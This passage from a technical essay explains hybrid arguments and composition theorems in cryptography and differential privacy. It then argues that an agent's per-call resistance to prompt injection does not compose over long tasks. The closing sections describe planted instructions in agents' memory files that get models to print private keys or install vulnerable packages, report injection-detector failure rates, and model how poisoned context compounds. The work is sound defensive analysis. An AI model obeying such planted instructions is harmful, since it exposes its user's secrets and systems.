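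### Encrypting many messages under one public key

In Shoup's encryption game, the attacker sees one encrypted message. In practice, a bank or a mail server receives millions under the same public key, and some of them may be related. A stronger game covers this case. The challenger generates the keys and flips one coin. The attacker then submits up to q pairs of messages, a left one and a right one of equal length, and can choose each pair after seeing the answers to earlier ones. Depending on the coin, the challenger encrypts either every left message or every right message, and the attacker has to guess which.

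The reduction receives only one encrypted message from the single-message game, and it can't complete the attacker's set by producing the other q − 1 itself. Those would have to match the hidden coin, and the reduction doesn't know whether its challenge contains a left or a right message. Bellare, Boldyreva and Micali give the same reason why simulation alone fails when a system has many users in *Public-Key Encryption in a Multi-user Setting* (2000).

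Hybrids remove the difficulty because the positions not passed to the challenger do not depend on its coin. Let H_i be the system that encrypts the right message for the first i pairs and the left message for all later ones. With q pairs, H_0 encrypts every left message and H_q every right one. *Lecture 3* (Katz, Anand and colleagues, 2004) covers the case of two messages, where the systems are left-left, right-left and right-right. If the attacker can tell left-left from right-left, the reduction passes the attacker's first pair to its challenger and encrypts the left message of the second pair itself. If the attacker can tell right-left from right-right, the reduction encrypts the right message of the first pair itself and passes the second pair to its challenger.

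With q messages, the reduction picks i at random. It encrypts the right message of each pair before the i-th, passes the i-th pair to its challenger, and encrypts the left message of each later pair. The attacker submits its pairs in plain text, so the reduction always has both messages to choose from, even if the attacker invents each pair in response to the last answer. As Villar, in *Security Models*, states the result, an attack with advantage ε on the long version yields an attack on the single-message version with advantage at least ε/q. (Measured as a distance from 1/2, each advantage is half the corresponding gap between the y values, and the halves cancel.)

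The reduction can encrypt messages itself only because the key is public. Katz and colleagues point out that the theorem is false for private-key encryption, where the sender and the receiver share one secret key. The one-time pad is a counterexample. It adds a secret random string to the message bit by bit, so that a 1 in the string flips the message bit and a 0 leaves it alone. For one message, every attacker's advantage is exactly zero. If the same string is used twice, however, an attacker can submit the pair (00, 00) and then the pair (00, 11). The two encrypted messages are identical if the challenger is encrypting the left messages and different if it is encrypting the right ones. The attacker therefore wins every time, although the theorem would limit its advantage to twice the single-message advantage, which is still zero.

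The bound fails because the reduction holds one message encrypted under a hidden key and cannot encrypt a second. Definitions for private-key encryption therefore let the attacker request encryptions of messages it chooses, even in the single-message game. A reduction can make the same requests to get the ciphertexts for the other positions. The one-time pad with a reused string fails this stricter single-message test, so the theorem no longer covers it.

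Components can also feed into one another. A pseudorandom generator G stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient program can tell from a random one. Malkin and Kang (2014) prove in *Hybrid Arguments* that if s is a random seed, G(G(s)) is also pseudorandom. The hybrid is G(r), where r is a truly random string as long as G(s). The reduction receives a string x that is either G(s) or truly random, and it gives the attacker G(x). The attacker therefore sees either G(G(s)) or G(r), and telling them apart would break G. Telling G(r) from a random string would break G directly. Each replacement adds at most ε to the attacker's advantage, so the total is at most 2ε.

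### Why a negligible loss stays negligible

The bound for q messages is q·ε. A polynomial-time attacker can submit only polynomially many pairs, so if ε is negligible, q·ε is too. The same reasoning applies to Rosulek's attacker with λ^42 guesses.

For example, let q = λ^3 and ε = 2^-λ. With 128-bit keys, q is 2^21 and the bound qε is 2^-107. With 256-bit keys, q rises to 2^24, but the bound falls to 2^-232. Doubling the key length adds three bits of loss and 128 bits of per-step security, for a net gain of 125 bits.

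In LibreTexts' *What Qualifies as "Negligible" Success Probability?*, Rosulek warns that the hybrid argument can be chained only a polynomial number of times. If each of 2^λ steps adds 2^-λ to the bound, the total is 1.

Engineers work with fixed numbers, and there the calculation is shorter still. A trillion components is about 2^40. If each has an advantage of at most 2^-128, the whole system has at most

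2^40 × 2^-128 = 2^-88

Rosulek lists the probability of winning this week's Powerball lottery as 2^-28. A probability of 2^-88 is therefore like winning that lottery and also having the next meteorite to hit the Earth land in the small printed square. If that is still too high, a designer can lengthen the keys by 40 bits to return to 2^-128.

However, 2^-128 is the chance that a single random guess at a key is correct. An attacker who makes 2^60 guesses succeeds against one key with probability 2^-68, so the bound for 2^40 keys is 2^-28, or about 1 in 270 million. The attacker can come close to this bound when the same message is encrypted under every key, because it can check each guess against all the encrypted messages at once.

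### The factor t

The factor t is a real weakness for some components and only a limit of the proof for others. When n users each receive q encrypted messages, the hybrid argument gives a factor of q·n. Bellare and colleagues proved that no general argument can do better. For any q and n, they can design an encryption scheme whose single-use advantage is at most about 1/(qn) but whose advantage over all the uses is at least 0.6.

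For example, suppose a scheme encrypts perfectly, except that each message independently has a 0.1% chance of being sent unencrypted. The advantage on one message is 0.1%. By the independence formula, the chance that at least one of 1,000 messages is sent unencrypted is 63%.

Particular schemes can do much better, and a proof whose loss stays small as the system grows is called tight. With a loose proof, cautious engineers must use longer keys, which slow every operation. Bellare and colleagues found a tight proof for El Gamal, a public-key scheme whose security depends on the difficulty of the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem. In this problem, an attacker receives g^x, g^y, and a third number, and must decide whether the third is g^(xy) or random. Anyone can scramble one such triple into a fresh triple of the same kind, genuine or random, without knowing which kind it is. The reduction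 can therefore replace all q·n encrypted messages in one step. Apart from a negligible term, the bound is twice the advantage against the Diffie-Hellman problem, however many users there are. The number of messages affects only the reduction's running time.

For Cramer-Shoup, a related scheme that also resists attackers who can get other encrypted messages decrypted, they could remove the number of users from the bound but not the number of messages. When an attacker can steal some users' keys, proofs usually lose a factor equal to the number of users. *Count Corruptions, Not Users* (Bellare, Riepel and colleagues, 2024) reduces this factor to the number of stolen keys, which is normally much smaller. *A Broadcast Authenticated Encryption with Keyword Search in the Standard Model* (2026) presents a scheme for searching encrypted data, designed to have a tight proof with many users and many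 messages.

Complexity theorists have studied the same loss outside encryption. *On Beating the Hybrid Argument* (Fefferman, Shaltiel and colleagues, 2013) considers a list of k pairs, each made of a random bit string and its parity, which is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones. The paper examines whether restricted circuits that guess parity only slightly better than chance can tell this list from one with random bits in place of the parities. The hybrid argument gives a bound on their advantage over chance that grows with k.

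They avoided the growth with a trick much like the one for El Gamal. For example, the pair (1011, 1) has the correct parity. Adding the string 0100 to the first part bit by bit, and that string's parity, 1, to the second, gives (1111, 0), which is also correct. The same step turns a wrong pair into another wrong pair. The reduction can therefore turn one challenge pair into as many fresh pairs as it needs and replace them together, so the circuits' advantage does not grow with the length of the list.

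This works only because the circuits are weak. A program that can take a majority vote could combine its slight successes. If it guesses each parity correctly 50.1% of the time, a test that counts its correct guesses has an advantage of only about 2.5% on 1,000 pairs, but about 95% on four million. The scheme that leaks one message in 1,000 has the same 0.1% gap per item, but the advantage against it reaches 63% after only 1,000 messages. The hybrid bound for 1,000 items is 100% for both schemes, since it has to cover every way a component can be weak.

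Fefferman and colleagues also observe that the loss is unavoidable in proofs that treat the component as a black box. In *Pseudorandomness Beating the Hybrid Argument for Insensitive Algorithms* (2026), Doron, Moshkovitz and colleagues instead look for structure in the program that uses the random bits. They call a randomised algorithm insensitive if changing one random bit in a correct run almost always leaves the answer correct. For such algorithms, they build generators without the usual requirement that each of the m output bits be unpredictable to within ε/m, though these generators guarantee somewhat less than full pseudorandomness.

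### What the proof needs

The hybrid argument relies on three things.

1. Each component has an ideal counterpart, and a proof limits how well any attacker within the budget can tell the two apart.
2. An efficient program can build all the other components, real and ideal, around the one under attack.
3. The designer can make the gap between the real and the ideal component as small as the number of components demands.

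A guarantee can sound reasonable and still fall short of the first requirement. In basic RSA, an early public-key scheme, each user publishes a large number N, and senders encrypt a message m as m^3 mod N, the remainder after dividing m^3 by N. Recovering a random m from one encrypted message is thought to be infeasible. But suppose a sender encrypts the same m for three users whose numbers are N_1, N_2 and N_3. The Chinese remainder theorem combines the three results into m^3 mod (N_1·N_2·N_3). Since m is smaller than each of the three numbers, m^3 is smaller than their product, so the remainder is m^3 itself and its ordinary cube root is the message. Johan Håstad's work made this attack well known.

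Basic RSA guaranteed only that the message is hard to recover. It didn't guarantee that an encryption of m looks like an encryption of something else, and anyone can check a guess at m by encrypting it and comparing the results. The hybrid argument therefore has no indistinguishable ciphertext to swap in. Bellare and colleagues proved that schemes meeting a stronger standard, where the attacker can't tell which of two messages was encrypted, remain secure with many users. They recommend using such schemes rather than patching RSA against one attack at a time.

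A fixed failure rate falls short of the third requirement. Suppose that each component has a gap of 0.1% and that the other two requirements hold. For 1,000 components the bound is

1,000 × 0.001 = 1

As with the union bound, a limit of 1 rules nothing out. Fefferman and colleagues describe the loss as negligible when the number of components is much less than 1/ε, and as a major stumbling block when it is comparable or larger. For a gap of 2^-128, 1/ε is far more than the number of messages people will ever send, but for a gap of 0.1% it is 1,000.

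A cryptographer who needed 1,000 components could offset the entire loss by adding ten bits to the key, because 2^10 is 1,024. The accounts assistant has no key to lengthen, and even if it had an ideal counterpart and an efficient simulation, the hybrid argument would give a bound of 20% for its 200 exposures at 0.1%, the same as the union bound.

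## Composition theorems and the conditions they need

A hybrid argument proves security for one design at a time, whereas a composition theorem covers a whole class of designs. If every part meets a stated definition and the designer follows stated rules for combining the parts, the whole is secure, with a security loss that the theorem specifies. But the definition has to be the right one. Cryptographers have written definitions that seemed right for a single use, and later found systems that leaked secrets even though every part met the definition.

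### Encrypting and authenticating a message

Encryption hides a message but does not stop anyone from altering it. With a one-time pad, flipping a bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the message, so an attacker who knows where the amount sits in a payment order can change it without decrypting anything. To detect such changes, the sender adds a tag from a message authentication code (MAC), a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. The receiver recomputes the tag with the same key and rejects the message if the tags differ. A MAC is secure if an attacker who has obtained tags for messages of its choice still cannot produce a valid tag for a new one.

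As Krawczyk (2001) noted in *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, the three most popular protocols of the time each combined the two parts differently:

- SSH, for remote logins, encrypted the message, computed a tag on the message and sent both (encrypt-and-MAC).
- SSL, for web traffic, computed a tag on the message and then encrypted the message and tag together (MAC-then-encrypt).
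- IPsec, for traffic between networked machines, encrypted the message and computed the tag on the encrypted text (encrypt-then-MAC).

Bellare and Namprempre (2000), in *Authenticated Encryption*, analysed the same three orders. They assumed only that the encryption resists an attacker who can request encryptions of chosen messages and that nobody can forge the MAC. For each order and security goal, they gave either a proof or a counterexample built from two secure parts.

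Encrypt-and-MAC can leak information even when the encryption is sound, because a secure MAC doesn't have to keep the message secret. A MAC could include the first letter of the message in every tag and still be impossible to forge. Ordinary MACs leak too, because most are deterministic and always give the same message the same tag. An attacker can therefore use the same two pairs of messages that defeat a reused one-time pad, comparing the tags instead of the encrypted messages.

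Encrypt-then-MAC avoids this because its tag depends only on the encrypted text and a separate key. Anyone with the encrypted text can pick a MAC key and compute such a tag, so the tag can't help an attacker learn the message. A reduction does this to turn an attack on the combination into an attack on the encryption alone. Tampering also fails because altered encrypted text needs a new valid tag, which would be a forgery.

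Both arguments need the two keys to be independent. A block cipher scrambles a block of text under a key, and anyone with the key can unscramble it. In a textbook example, the sender encrypts a message m by attaching a random string r and scrambling the result, then computes the tag by applying the unscrambling operation to the encrypted text. Both parts are secure with separate keys, but if they share a key, the tag is just m with r attached, so the sender transmits m in the clear. O'Neill's lecture slides, *Authenticated Encryption*, recommend deriving two keys from a single master key and call direct reuse error-prone, although it can work if done correctly.

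MAC-then-encrypt fails in a less obvious way. Krawczyk's counterexample encodes each 0 in the message as 00 and each 1 as 01 or 10, chosen at random, then applies a one-time pad, so the encryption has perfect secrecy. But an attacker can flip both bits of one pair in transit. If the original bit was 1, the flip swaps 01 and 10, which both decode to 1, so the tag matches and the receiver accepts. If the bit was 0, the pair becomes 11, which isn't a valid code, and the receiver rejects. The attacker can therefore learn one bit of a password from whether the login succeeds. The same attack works against encrypt-and-MAC.

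Krawczyk also proved that MAC-then-encrypt is secure with the two types of encryption that SSL commonly used. An order that is insecure in general can therefore be secure with particular components, but changing any component requires a new proof. Krawczyk warned that even changes that preserve the encryption's secrecy could make the combination insecure.

Designers can also misapply the encrypt-then-MAC theorem. *Reconsidering Generic Composition*, by Namprempre, Rogaway and Shrimpton, found that the international standard ISO 19772 cited Bellare and Namprempre's result for a scheme that is trivial to break. The theorem treats the initialisation vector, an extra input to common encryption methods, as a random string at the front of the encrypted text. The standard neither required the vector to be random nor covered it with the MAC. In CBC, a widely used method, changing a bit of the vector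 changes the same bit in the first block of the decrypted message, and the tag still matches.

Namprempre and colleagues then examined 160 ways of combining this type of encryption with a MAC. They found eight that are always secure with good bounds, two with weaker bounds and two that they could not settle. They called the other 148 meaningless or wrong. Some of the eight compute the tag before encrypting, so the familiar advice that only encrypt-then-MAC works is true only for the type of encryption in the original theorem. Security also depends on how a scheme is used. O'Neill's slides list the file compressor WinZip as insecure despite its encrypt-then-MAC order, because people used it in ways that the security model didn't cover.

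### Zero-knowledge proofs in sequence

A zero-knowledge proof lets one program, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the prover can show that a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries share a colour, without revealing the colouring.

The definition uses a simulator to make "without revealing anything else" precise. For every efficient verifier, including one that cheats, there must be an efficient program, the simulator, that receives only the statement and produces conversations that no efficient program can tell from real ones. The verifier learns nothing else from a real conversation because it could have produced a similar one by itself.

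Many of these proofs need repetition. If a lying prover has a 1/2 chance of escaping detection in each run, it escapes detection 20 runs in a row with probability 2^-20, or about one in a million. The repetition is only useful if the 20 runs together still reveal nothing.

Under the original definition, by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, a protocol can be zero-knowledge when run once but not when run twice in a row. Goldreich and Krawczyk (1990) constructed an example in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*. It relies on a fixed list of strings that the prover, which has unlimited computing power, can work out. No efficient program can find a string on the list, or distinguish a random entry from a random string of the same length. The verifier sends the prover a string. If the string is on the list, the prover replies with a secret. Otherwise, it replies with a random entry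 from the list, which the verifier can send back in the second run to get the secret.

In a single run, the verifier has only a negligible chance of sending a listed string, so it receives a string that looks random. A simulator can imitate this by sending a random string. But the string the verifier receives in the first run is a listed one, so a cheating verifier can send it back in the second run and get the secret.

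*Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Goldreich and Oren, 1994) strengthened the definition of zero-knowledge to let the verifier start with any extra string y. In this version, called auxiliary-input zero-knowledge, the simulator receives the same y, and its output must be indistinguishable from the real conversation for every y. The protocol with the list fails this test because y could be one of the listed strings, and the simulator would then have to produce a secret that it can't compute.

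Goldreich and Oren proved that auxiliary-input zero-knowledge survives sequential repetition. Let h_i be the record of everything that has happened up to the end of run i. Their simulator for the whole sequence calls the simulator for each run in turn and passes it the record so far:

h_i = M_i(x_i, h_(i−1))

Here M_i is the simulator for run i and x_i is the statement proved in it. The proof uses a hybrid argument to show that the simulated sequence is indistinguishable from the real one. Hybrid i has i real runs followed by simulated ones. Any program that tells the two sequences apart must also tell hybrid i − 1 from hybrid i for some i. These two hybrids differ only in whether run i is real or simulated, and in both cases it follows i − 1 real runs.

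The gap between the neighbours is an average over all the histories that those earlier runs could have produced, so at least one history has a gap at least that large. Supplying that history as y produces a verifier that defeats the simulator for a single run, which contradicts the definition. The history could be any of them, including a very rare one, so a simulator that worked only for typical histories would not be enough.

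The theorem allows any fixed number of runs. The number may also grow with the length of the statement, as long as every run uses a protocol from the same finite set.

The original definition of zero-knowledge composes more reliably when the prover is an efficient program, as realistic provers are. Birrell and Vadhan (2009) proved in *Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proofs with Efficient Provers* that a protocol meeting the definition with such a prover remains zero-knowledge over any constant number of sequential runs on the same statement.

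### Zero-knowledge proofs in parallel

Twenty runs of a three-message proof take 60 messages in sequence but only three in parallel, because each message can carry one part from every run. Even an auxiliary-input zero-knowledge proof may stop being zero-knowledge when run in parallel. Goldreich and Krawczyk gave the first unconditional counterexample, and *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols*, by Canetti, explains it using puzzles.

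Suppose the prover can solve any puzzle, while the verifier can neither solve puzzles nor recognise a correct solution. They first run an ordinary zero-knowledge proof and then continue as follows.

1. The prover sends the verifier a puzzle.
2. The verifier replies with an attempted solution and a puzzle of its own.
3. If the solution is correct, the prover reveals its secret. If not, it sends a solution to the verifier's puzzle.

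A single run is safe because the verifier can't solve the prover's puzzle, and the prover's solution to the verifier's own puzzle looks to the verifier like a random string. But a verifier with two sessions open at once receives two puzzles, p1 and p2. In the first session, it replies with a wrong solution and sends p2 as its own puzzle. The prover solves p2, the verifier submits that solution in the second session, and the prover reveals the secret.

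The attack fails when the sessions run in sequence, because the prover doesn't issue p2 until the first session has ended and can no longer supply a solution. The auxiliary input y covers everything the verifier knows when a run starts, but not information that arrives from elsewhere during the run.

The difficulty extends to natural protocols. Goldreich and Krawczyk also studied three-message proofs in which a lying prover has only a negligible chance of success. They showed that if such a proof can be proved zero-knowledge using a simulator that treats the verifier as a black box, then an efficient program can check the statement without the prover. All the zero-knowledge proofs known at the time relied on such simulators. Running the classic proofs in parallel produces three-message protocols of this kind, so the standard method can't show that they are zero-knowledge unless the problems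 they concern are easy.

### Universal composability

A protocol on the internet runs alongside copies of itself and also alongside other protocols that its designer has never seen. Canetti's tutorial illustrates this with a sealed-bid auction. Each bidder first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the bid without revealing it, and opens it once all the bids are in. In Pedersen's scheme, the commitment to a bid x is c = g^x · h^r, where g and h are public and r is random. The scheme hides x perfectly, and the bidder can't open c to a different value. But a rival can multiply c by g and publish the result, which is a commitment to x + 1. When the first bidder reveals x and r, the rival reveals x + 1 and r and wins by one, even though both security properties still hold.

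*Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) proposes a definition of security intended to hold when a protocol runs alongside any others. The definition compares a real protocol π with an ideal process and involves three further programs.

- The ideal functionality, F, is a trusted party that performs the task correctly by definition. For commitments, F takes x from the committer, tells the receiver only that a commitment exists, and passes on x when the committer asks to open it.
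- The environment, Z, stands for everything outside the protocol, such as other protocols, their users and attacks on them. It chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and can exchange messages with the attacker at any time. At the end it outputs 0 or 1.
- The simulator, S, takes the attacker's place in the ideal process. It has access only to what F allows an attacker to see, and from this it must produce everything that the real attacker would have shown Z.

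The protocol π universally composes, or UC-realises F, if for every efficient attacker A there is a simulator S such that for every efficient environment Z

| Pr[Z outputs 1 with π and A] − Pr[Z outputs 1 with F and S] |

is negligible. In the older definition that Canetti started from, the environment only supplied inputs at the beginning and collected outputs at the end. That version guarantees security only if no two protocol runs overlap. Allowing Z to communicate with the attacker throughout the run covers attacks like the one with two puzzles.

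The composition operation is substitution. Lecture notes by Canetti, Kalai and shelat (2004), *Universal Composability*, describe it as replacing every call to the ideal version with a run of the real protocol and treating that run's outputs as the answer. If ρ is a larger protocol that calls F, write ρ^π for the version that runs π instead. The theorem is:

if π UC-realises F, then no efficient environment can tell ρ^π from ρ

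It follows that if ρ UC-realises a larger task G using F, then ρ^π UC-realises G without F. For example, a designer can prove an auction secure using ideal commitments, then replace them with a real commitment protocol.

The proof is again a hybrid argument. If ρ makes up to m calls, each hybrid replaces one more run of π with F and its simulator. The reduction is a new environment Z′ that contains the original environment Z, the protocol ρ and all the other calls, and interacts with a single instance of either π or F. The definition covers every efficient environment, including Z′. If it allows a gap of at most ε for one instance, the gap for the whole system is at most mε.

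Z′ must run the other instances itself. As with the hybrid argument for private-key encryption, this fails if they share a secret key with the instance under test, so the basic theorem requires that separate instances share no secrets. Canetti and Tal Rabin later proved a version for instances that share some state, such as one signing key, under explicit rules for its use.

### The price of holding in every context

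According to Canetti's tutorial, practically any cryptographic task has a protocol that meets the older definition. The universal definition is impossible to meet for many of these tasks. Canetti and Fischlin proved in *Universally Composable Commitments* that two parties can't achieve a UC-secure commitment in the plain model, where they start with only a connection between them.

A traditional zero-knowledge simulator guesses the verifier's question and prepares an answer. If it guesses wrong, it restarts the verifier from a saved copy and tries again. This doesn't work with an environment that runs alongside other systems, because the simulator can't take back a message it has already sent.

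When a cheating committer sends its commitment string, the simulator must extract the committed value from the string and give it to F at that moment. In the plain model, the simulator has no ability that an ordinary receiver lacks. If it can extract the value, a dishonest receiver can run the same program on an honest committer's string and learn the value before it is opened, which breaks the commitment's secrecy.

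A trusted setup removes the contradiction by giving the simulator an advantage. The usual setup is a common reference string, a random string that both parties trust was generated honestly. In the ideal process, the simulator generates the string and can build in a hidden trapdoor that lets it extract committed values. A real receiver has the string but not the trapdoor. Canetti and Fischlin constructed UC-secure commitments this way. The guarantee depends on an honest setup, because anyone who secretly generated the string with a trapdoor could read every commitment.

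### Differential privacy

Composition theorems don't need the negligible gaps used in the cryptographic theorems above. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, allows each step to leak a noticeable amount and tracks the total.

It applies to mechanisms, which are randomised programs that answer questions about a dataset. A mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set S of possible answers,

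Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) is in S]

With ε = 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. A simple mechanism with this property answers a yes-or-no question about Bob truthfully 52.5% of the time and falsely 47.5% of the time, since 52.5/47.5 is about 1.105. For a count, such as the number of employees with diabetes, a mechanism can add random noise with an average size of 10.

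Suppose an analyst asks k questions and each answer is ε-differentially private. The probability of a whole series of answers is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Changing one person's data changes each of these probabilities by at most a factor of e^ε, so it changes their product by at most a factor of e^(kε). This result is called basic composition. For 100 questions with ε = 0.1 each, the total ε is 100 × 0.1 = 10.

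The proof still works if the analyst is adaptive and chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Once those answers are fixed, so is the next question, and the mechanism that answers it meets the bound of e^ε for any question it accepts. The bound therefore holds at every step after every possible history, and the questions and answers can depend on each other in any way that keeps this true.

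The requirement fails if the mechanism reuses its noise. Suppose an analyst asks how many employees have diabetes, and then how many employees other than Bob have it. The true counts are 42 and 41. If the mechanism adds the same noise, say −8.3, to both, its answers are 33.7 and 32.7, and the difference shows that Bob has diabetes. Each answer is private on its own, but given the first answer, the second is a fixed number that depends on Bob's data, so no finite ε limits how much his data can change its probability. Adding fresh noise to every answer prevents this.

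Basic composition is pessimistic because it assumes that every answer leaks as much as possible in the same direction. In the yes-or-no mechanism, this would mean that all 100 answers about Bob were truthful, which has a probability of about 10^-28. Normally, some answers point towards the truth and others away from it, and much of the leakage cancels out. Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan used this in 2010 to prove advanced composition:

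total ε = ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1)

Here δ is a small extra failure probability that covers the rare runs in which too many answers leak in the same direction. The first term allows for chance variation, which grows only with the square root of k. The second bounds the average leakage, about ε² per answer. For 100 mechanisms at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^-6, the terms are 5.26 and 1.05, for a total of about 6.3. The proof treats the leakage as a random walk whose next step may depend on the path so far, so it also holds against an adaptive analyst.

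| Mechanisms | ε of each | Basic total | Advanced total (δ = 10^-6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 6.3 |

For 10 mechanisms, basic composition gives the tighter bound, though both bounds are valid. A total of 6.3 is still a weak guarantee, because it allows Bob's data to change the probability of some answers by a factor of about 550, compared with about 22,000 for a total of 10. In practice, a designer chooses the total first. To keep the total at 1 over 100 questions, basic composition allows ε = 0.01 per answer and advanced composition allows about 0.018, so advanced composition needs only a little more than half as much noise.

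### Conditions common to the theorems

All these theorems start from a precise definition of each part's guarantee, given as a game, a simulator or a ratio of probabilities. The guarantee has to cover everything the part will encounter in the larger system. The theorems also state what the parts may share.

| Theorem | Contexts or histories that the guarantee must cover | Rule for shared state |
|---|---|---|
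| Encrypt-then-MAC | Any messages for which the attacker has already obtained encryptions and tags | Separate keys, and a tag that covers the whole encrypted text |
| Sequential zero-knowledge | Any information that the verifier holds when a run begins | Earlier records may carry over, but runs may not overlap |
| Universal composability | Any efficient environment, active throughout the run | No shared secrets between instances, except under a theorem that allows them |
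| Differential privacy | Any earlier questions and answers | All mechanisms may read the same data, with fresh noise for each answer |

Information-flow properties also compose only under conditions of this type. The rules for shared state differ because each proof has to isolate one part while the rest keeps running. Sharing the dataset is harmless in differential privacy because the definition already assumes that the attacker may know everyone else's data. Encryption definitions assume that a key has no other use, so sharing one is dangerous.

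A larger per-step failure rate raises the whole-task bound but doesn't invalidate it. If the accounts assistant's 0.1% rate held after every history an attacker could create, 18.1% would be a valid upper limit on its whole-task failure rate, without any security parameter or ideal model.

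## Why a model's resistance at each call does not compose

A developer who reports that a model resists 99.9% of injected instructions has usually tested it on single messages, each in a fresh conversation. To extend that figure to a month with 200 exposures, the developer would need the parts of a hybrid argument: an ideal step to compare with, a way to shrink the gap between the real and ideal steps as tasks get longer, and a reduction from an attack on the whole assistant to an attack on one call. The rate would also have to hold in whatever context the earlier steps produced.

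### Which instructions an ideal step would follow

An ideal component is easy to define for encryption but hard to define for an agent step. An ideal step would follow every legitimate instruction in its context and no others, and nobody has a general rule for deciding which instructions are legitimate.

The reference assistant that never obeys outside text is useful for judging whether a particular payment was a failure, but it makes a poor ideal component because users want agents to follow some outside text. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training models against injection, gives the example of a tool result that asks the agent to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. Suppose 5% of the accounts assistant's exposures contain an instruction like this, which the owner would want it to follow. The real assistant then differs from the reference version at those exposures even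 with no attacker present. Over 200 exposures the hybrid bound is 200 × 0.05 = 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

The alternative is an ideal step that follows only legitimate instructions, but the same words can be legitimate in one case and not in another. Suppose a supplier's email asks the firm to pay future invoices into a new bank account. The owner wants the assistant to comply if the supplier wrote the email, but not if a thief has taken over the supplier's mailbox.

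Published criteria disagree about such cases. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor that checks outside text against a written list of rules. Under one rule, an instruction is not an injection if it comes from the source that the user told the agent to read, so a request in Alice's email is acceptable when the task is to read Alice's email. The thief's request would pass because the owner asked the assistant to read suppliers' emails, but the comparison with the reference assistant would count the resulting payment as a failure. Another rule, about other people's personal data, applies only to one benchmark. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies injection attacks, has a judge decide which actions the user's task authorises and suggests that developers set finer criteria for each application.

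Even a developer who settled the criteria for one application would need a program that applies them, because the reduction has to run the ideal steps. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares its defence with the shadow stack, which keeps a protected copy of a program's return addresses. A processor can check exactly whether two addresses match, but there is no such exact test for malicious intent, so the defence uses a trained language model as the judge. Nobody has proved an upper bound on that model's error rate.

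### Nothing plays the part of key length

A cryptographer can make up for the security lost in combining many components by adding a few bits to the key, but an agent's developer can't rely on a newer model to do the same. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted malicious instructions in the files that coding agents consult for project rules and user preferences. They ran ten trials for each of three attacks: printing the user's private login key, installing a vulnerable software package, and recommending a particular credit card. Claude Opus 4.7 followed the instructions in 30% of trials and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 63%, but GPT-5.5 followed them in 60% and the older GPT-5.2 in only 23%. GPT-5.2 did better partly because it accepted the package instruction but never ran the install command.

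Voting over repeated samples comes closer, but it can't help with an email that misleads most of the samples. Developers can also make a detector stricter, but it will then raise more false alarms, and existing detectors differ widely on this trade-off. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of detector on long documents. On synthetic research papers, DataSentinel flagged every clean paper, and a detector built on the DeBERTa language model missed every attack. PIShield raised no false alarms but missed 34% of the attacked papers and 85% of the attacked email threads.

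### From the whole assistant to one call

If an attacker can make the accounts assistant fail in 40% of months, a reduction would turn this into an attack on a single call that succeeds at least 40%/200 = 0.2% of the time, which would contradict a guarantee of 0.1%. The reduction would pick one of the month's 200 exposures at random, say the 137th, run the assistant through the first 136 items itself, and pass the next item to the call under test.

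That call would also have to read the 136 earlier items, but the developer's guarantee covers only a call with a fresh context. The reduction has built an attack that the single-call game doesn't allow, so it doesn't contradict the guarantee. The hybrid argument fails for private-key encryption for a similar reason.

The developer could change the game so that the attacker supplies the entire context, much as auxiliary-input zero-knowledge lets a verifier start with any string. Anyone who can run the model could then carry out the reduction, and the proof would lose only a factor of 200. The hard part would then be establishing the single-call rate, which must hold in the worst context an attacker can construct.

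Cryptographers also have a second reduction, which shows that breaking one component would let an attacker solve a problem, such as decisional Diffie-Hellman, that many people have tried and failed to solve. Injection resistance has no such reduction. Finding a text that a model obeys would not contradict any other belief about mathematics or computing, so the only reason to expect a low rate of successful injections is that past attacks failed.

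### A two-state example

The shared context does more damage than any of these gaps. Wang and colleagues write the agent's next action as

a_t ~ π(a | τ_(t−1))

where π is the agent, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and τ_(t−1) is everything that has happened up to the previous step. One successful plant can therefore affect every later action.

Suppose the assistant's context starts clean. At each step with a clean context, the assistant fails outright with probability 0.1%, and with probability 1% it takes in planted content without doing harm yet. For example, it might read an email stating that the owner has pre-approved all invoices from one sender, and copy that into its notes. Once the context contains planted content, every later step fails with probability 20%.

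A tester who measures steps in clean contexts finds a failure rate of 0.1% and predicts that 1 − 0.999^50 = 4.9% of 50-step tasks will fail. To find the true figure, add up the ways of getting through the task safely. The context stays clean for all 50 steps with probability 0.989^50 = 57.5%. Otherwise the assistant takes in planted content at some step j and gets through the remaining 50 − j steps at 80% each:

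Σ 0.989^(j−1) × 0.01 × 0.8^(50−j) = 3.0%, summing over j = 1 to 50

Together these come to 60.6%, so 39.4% of tasks fail.

| Steps | Predicted from the clean rate | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 20.2% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 88.5% |

A run that takes in planted content fails after about five more steps on average, so almost every intake leads to a failure. The history-dependent rate therefore rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, the sum of the two clean-step probabilities. More tests in clean contexts would only measure the 0.1% more precisely.

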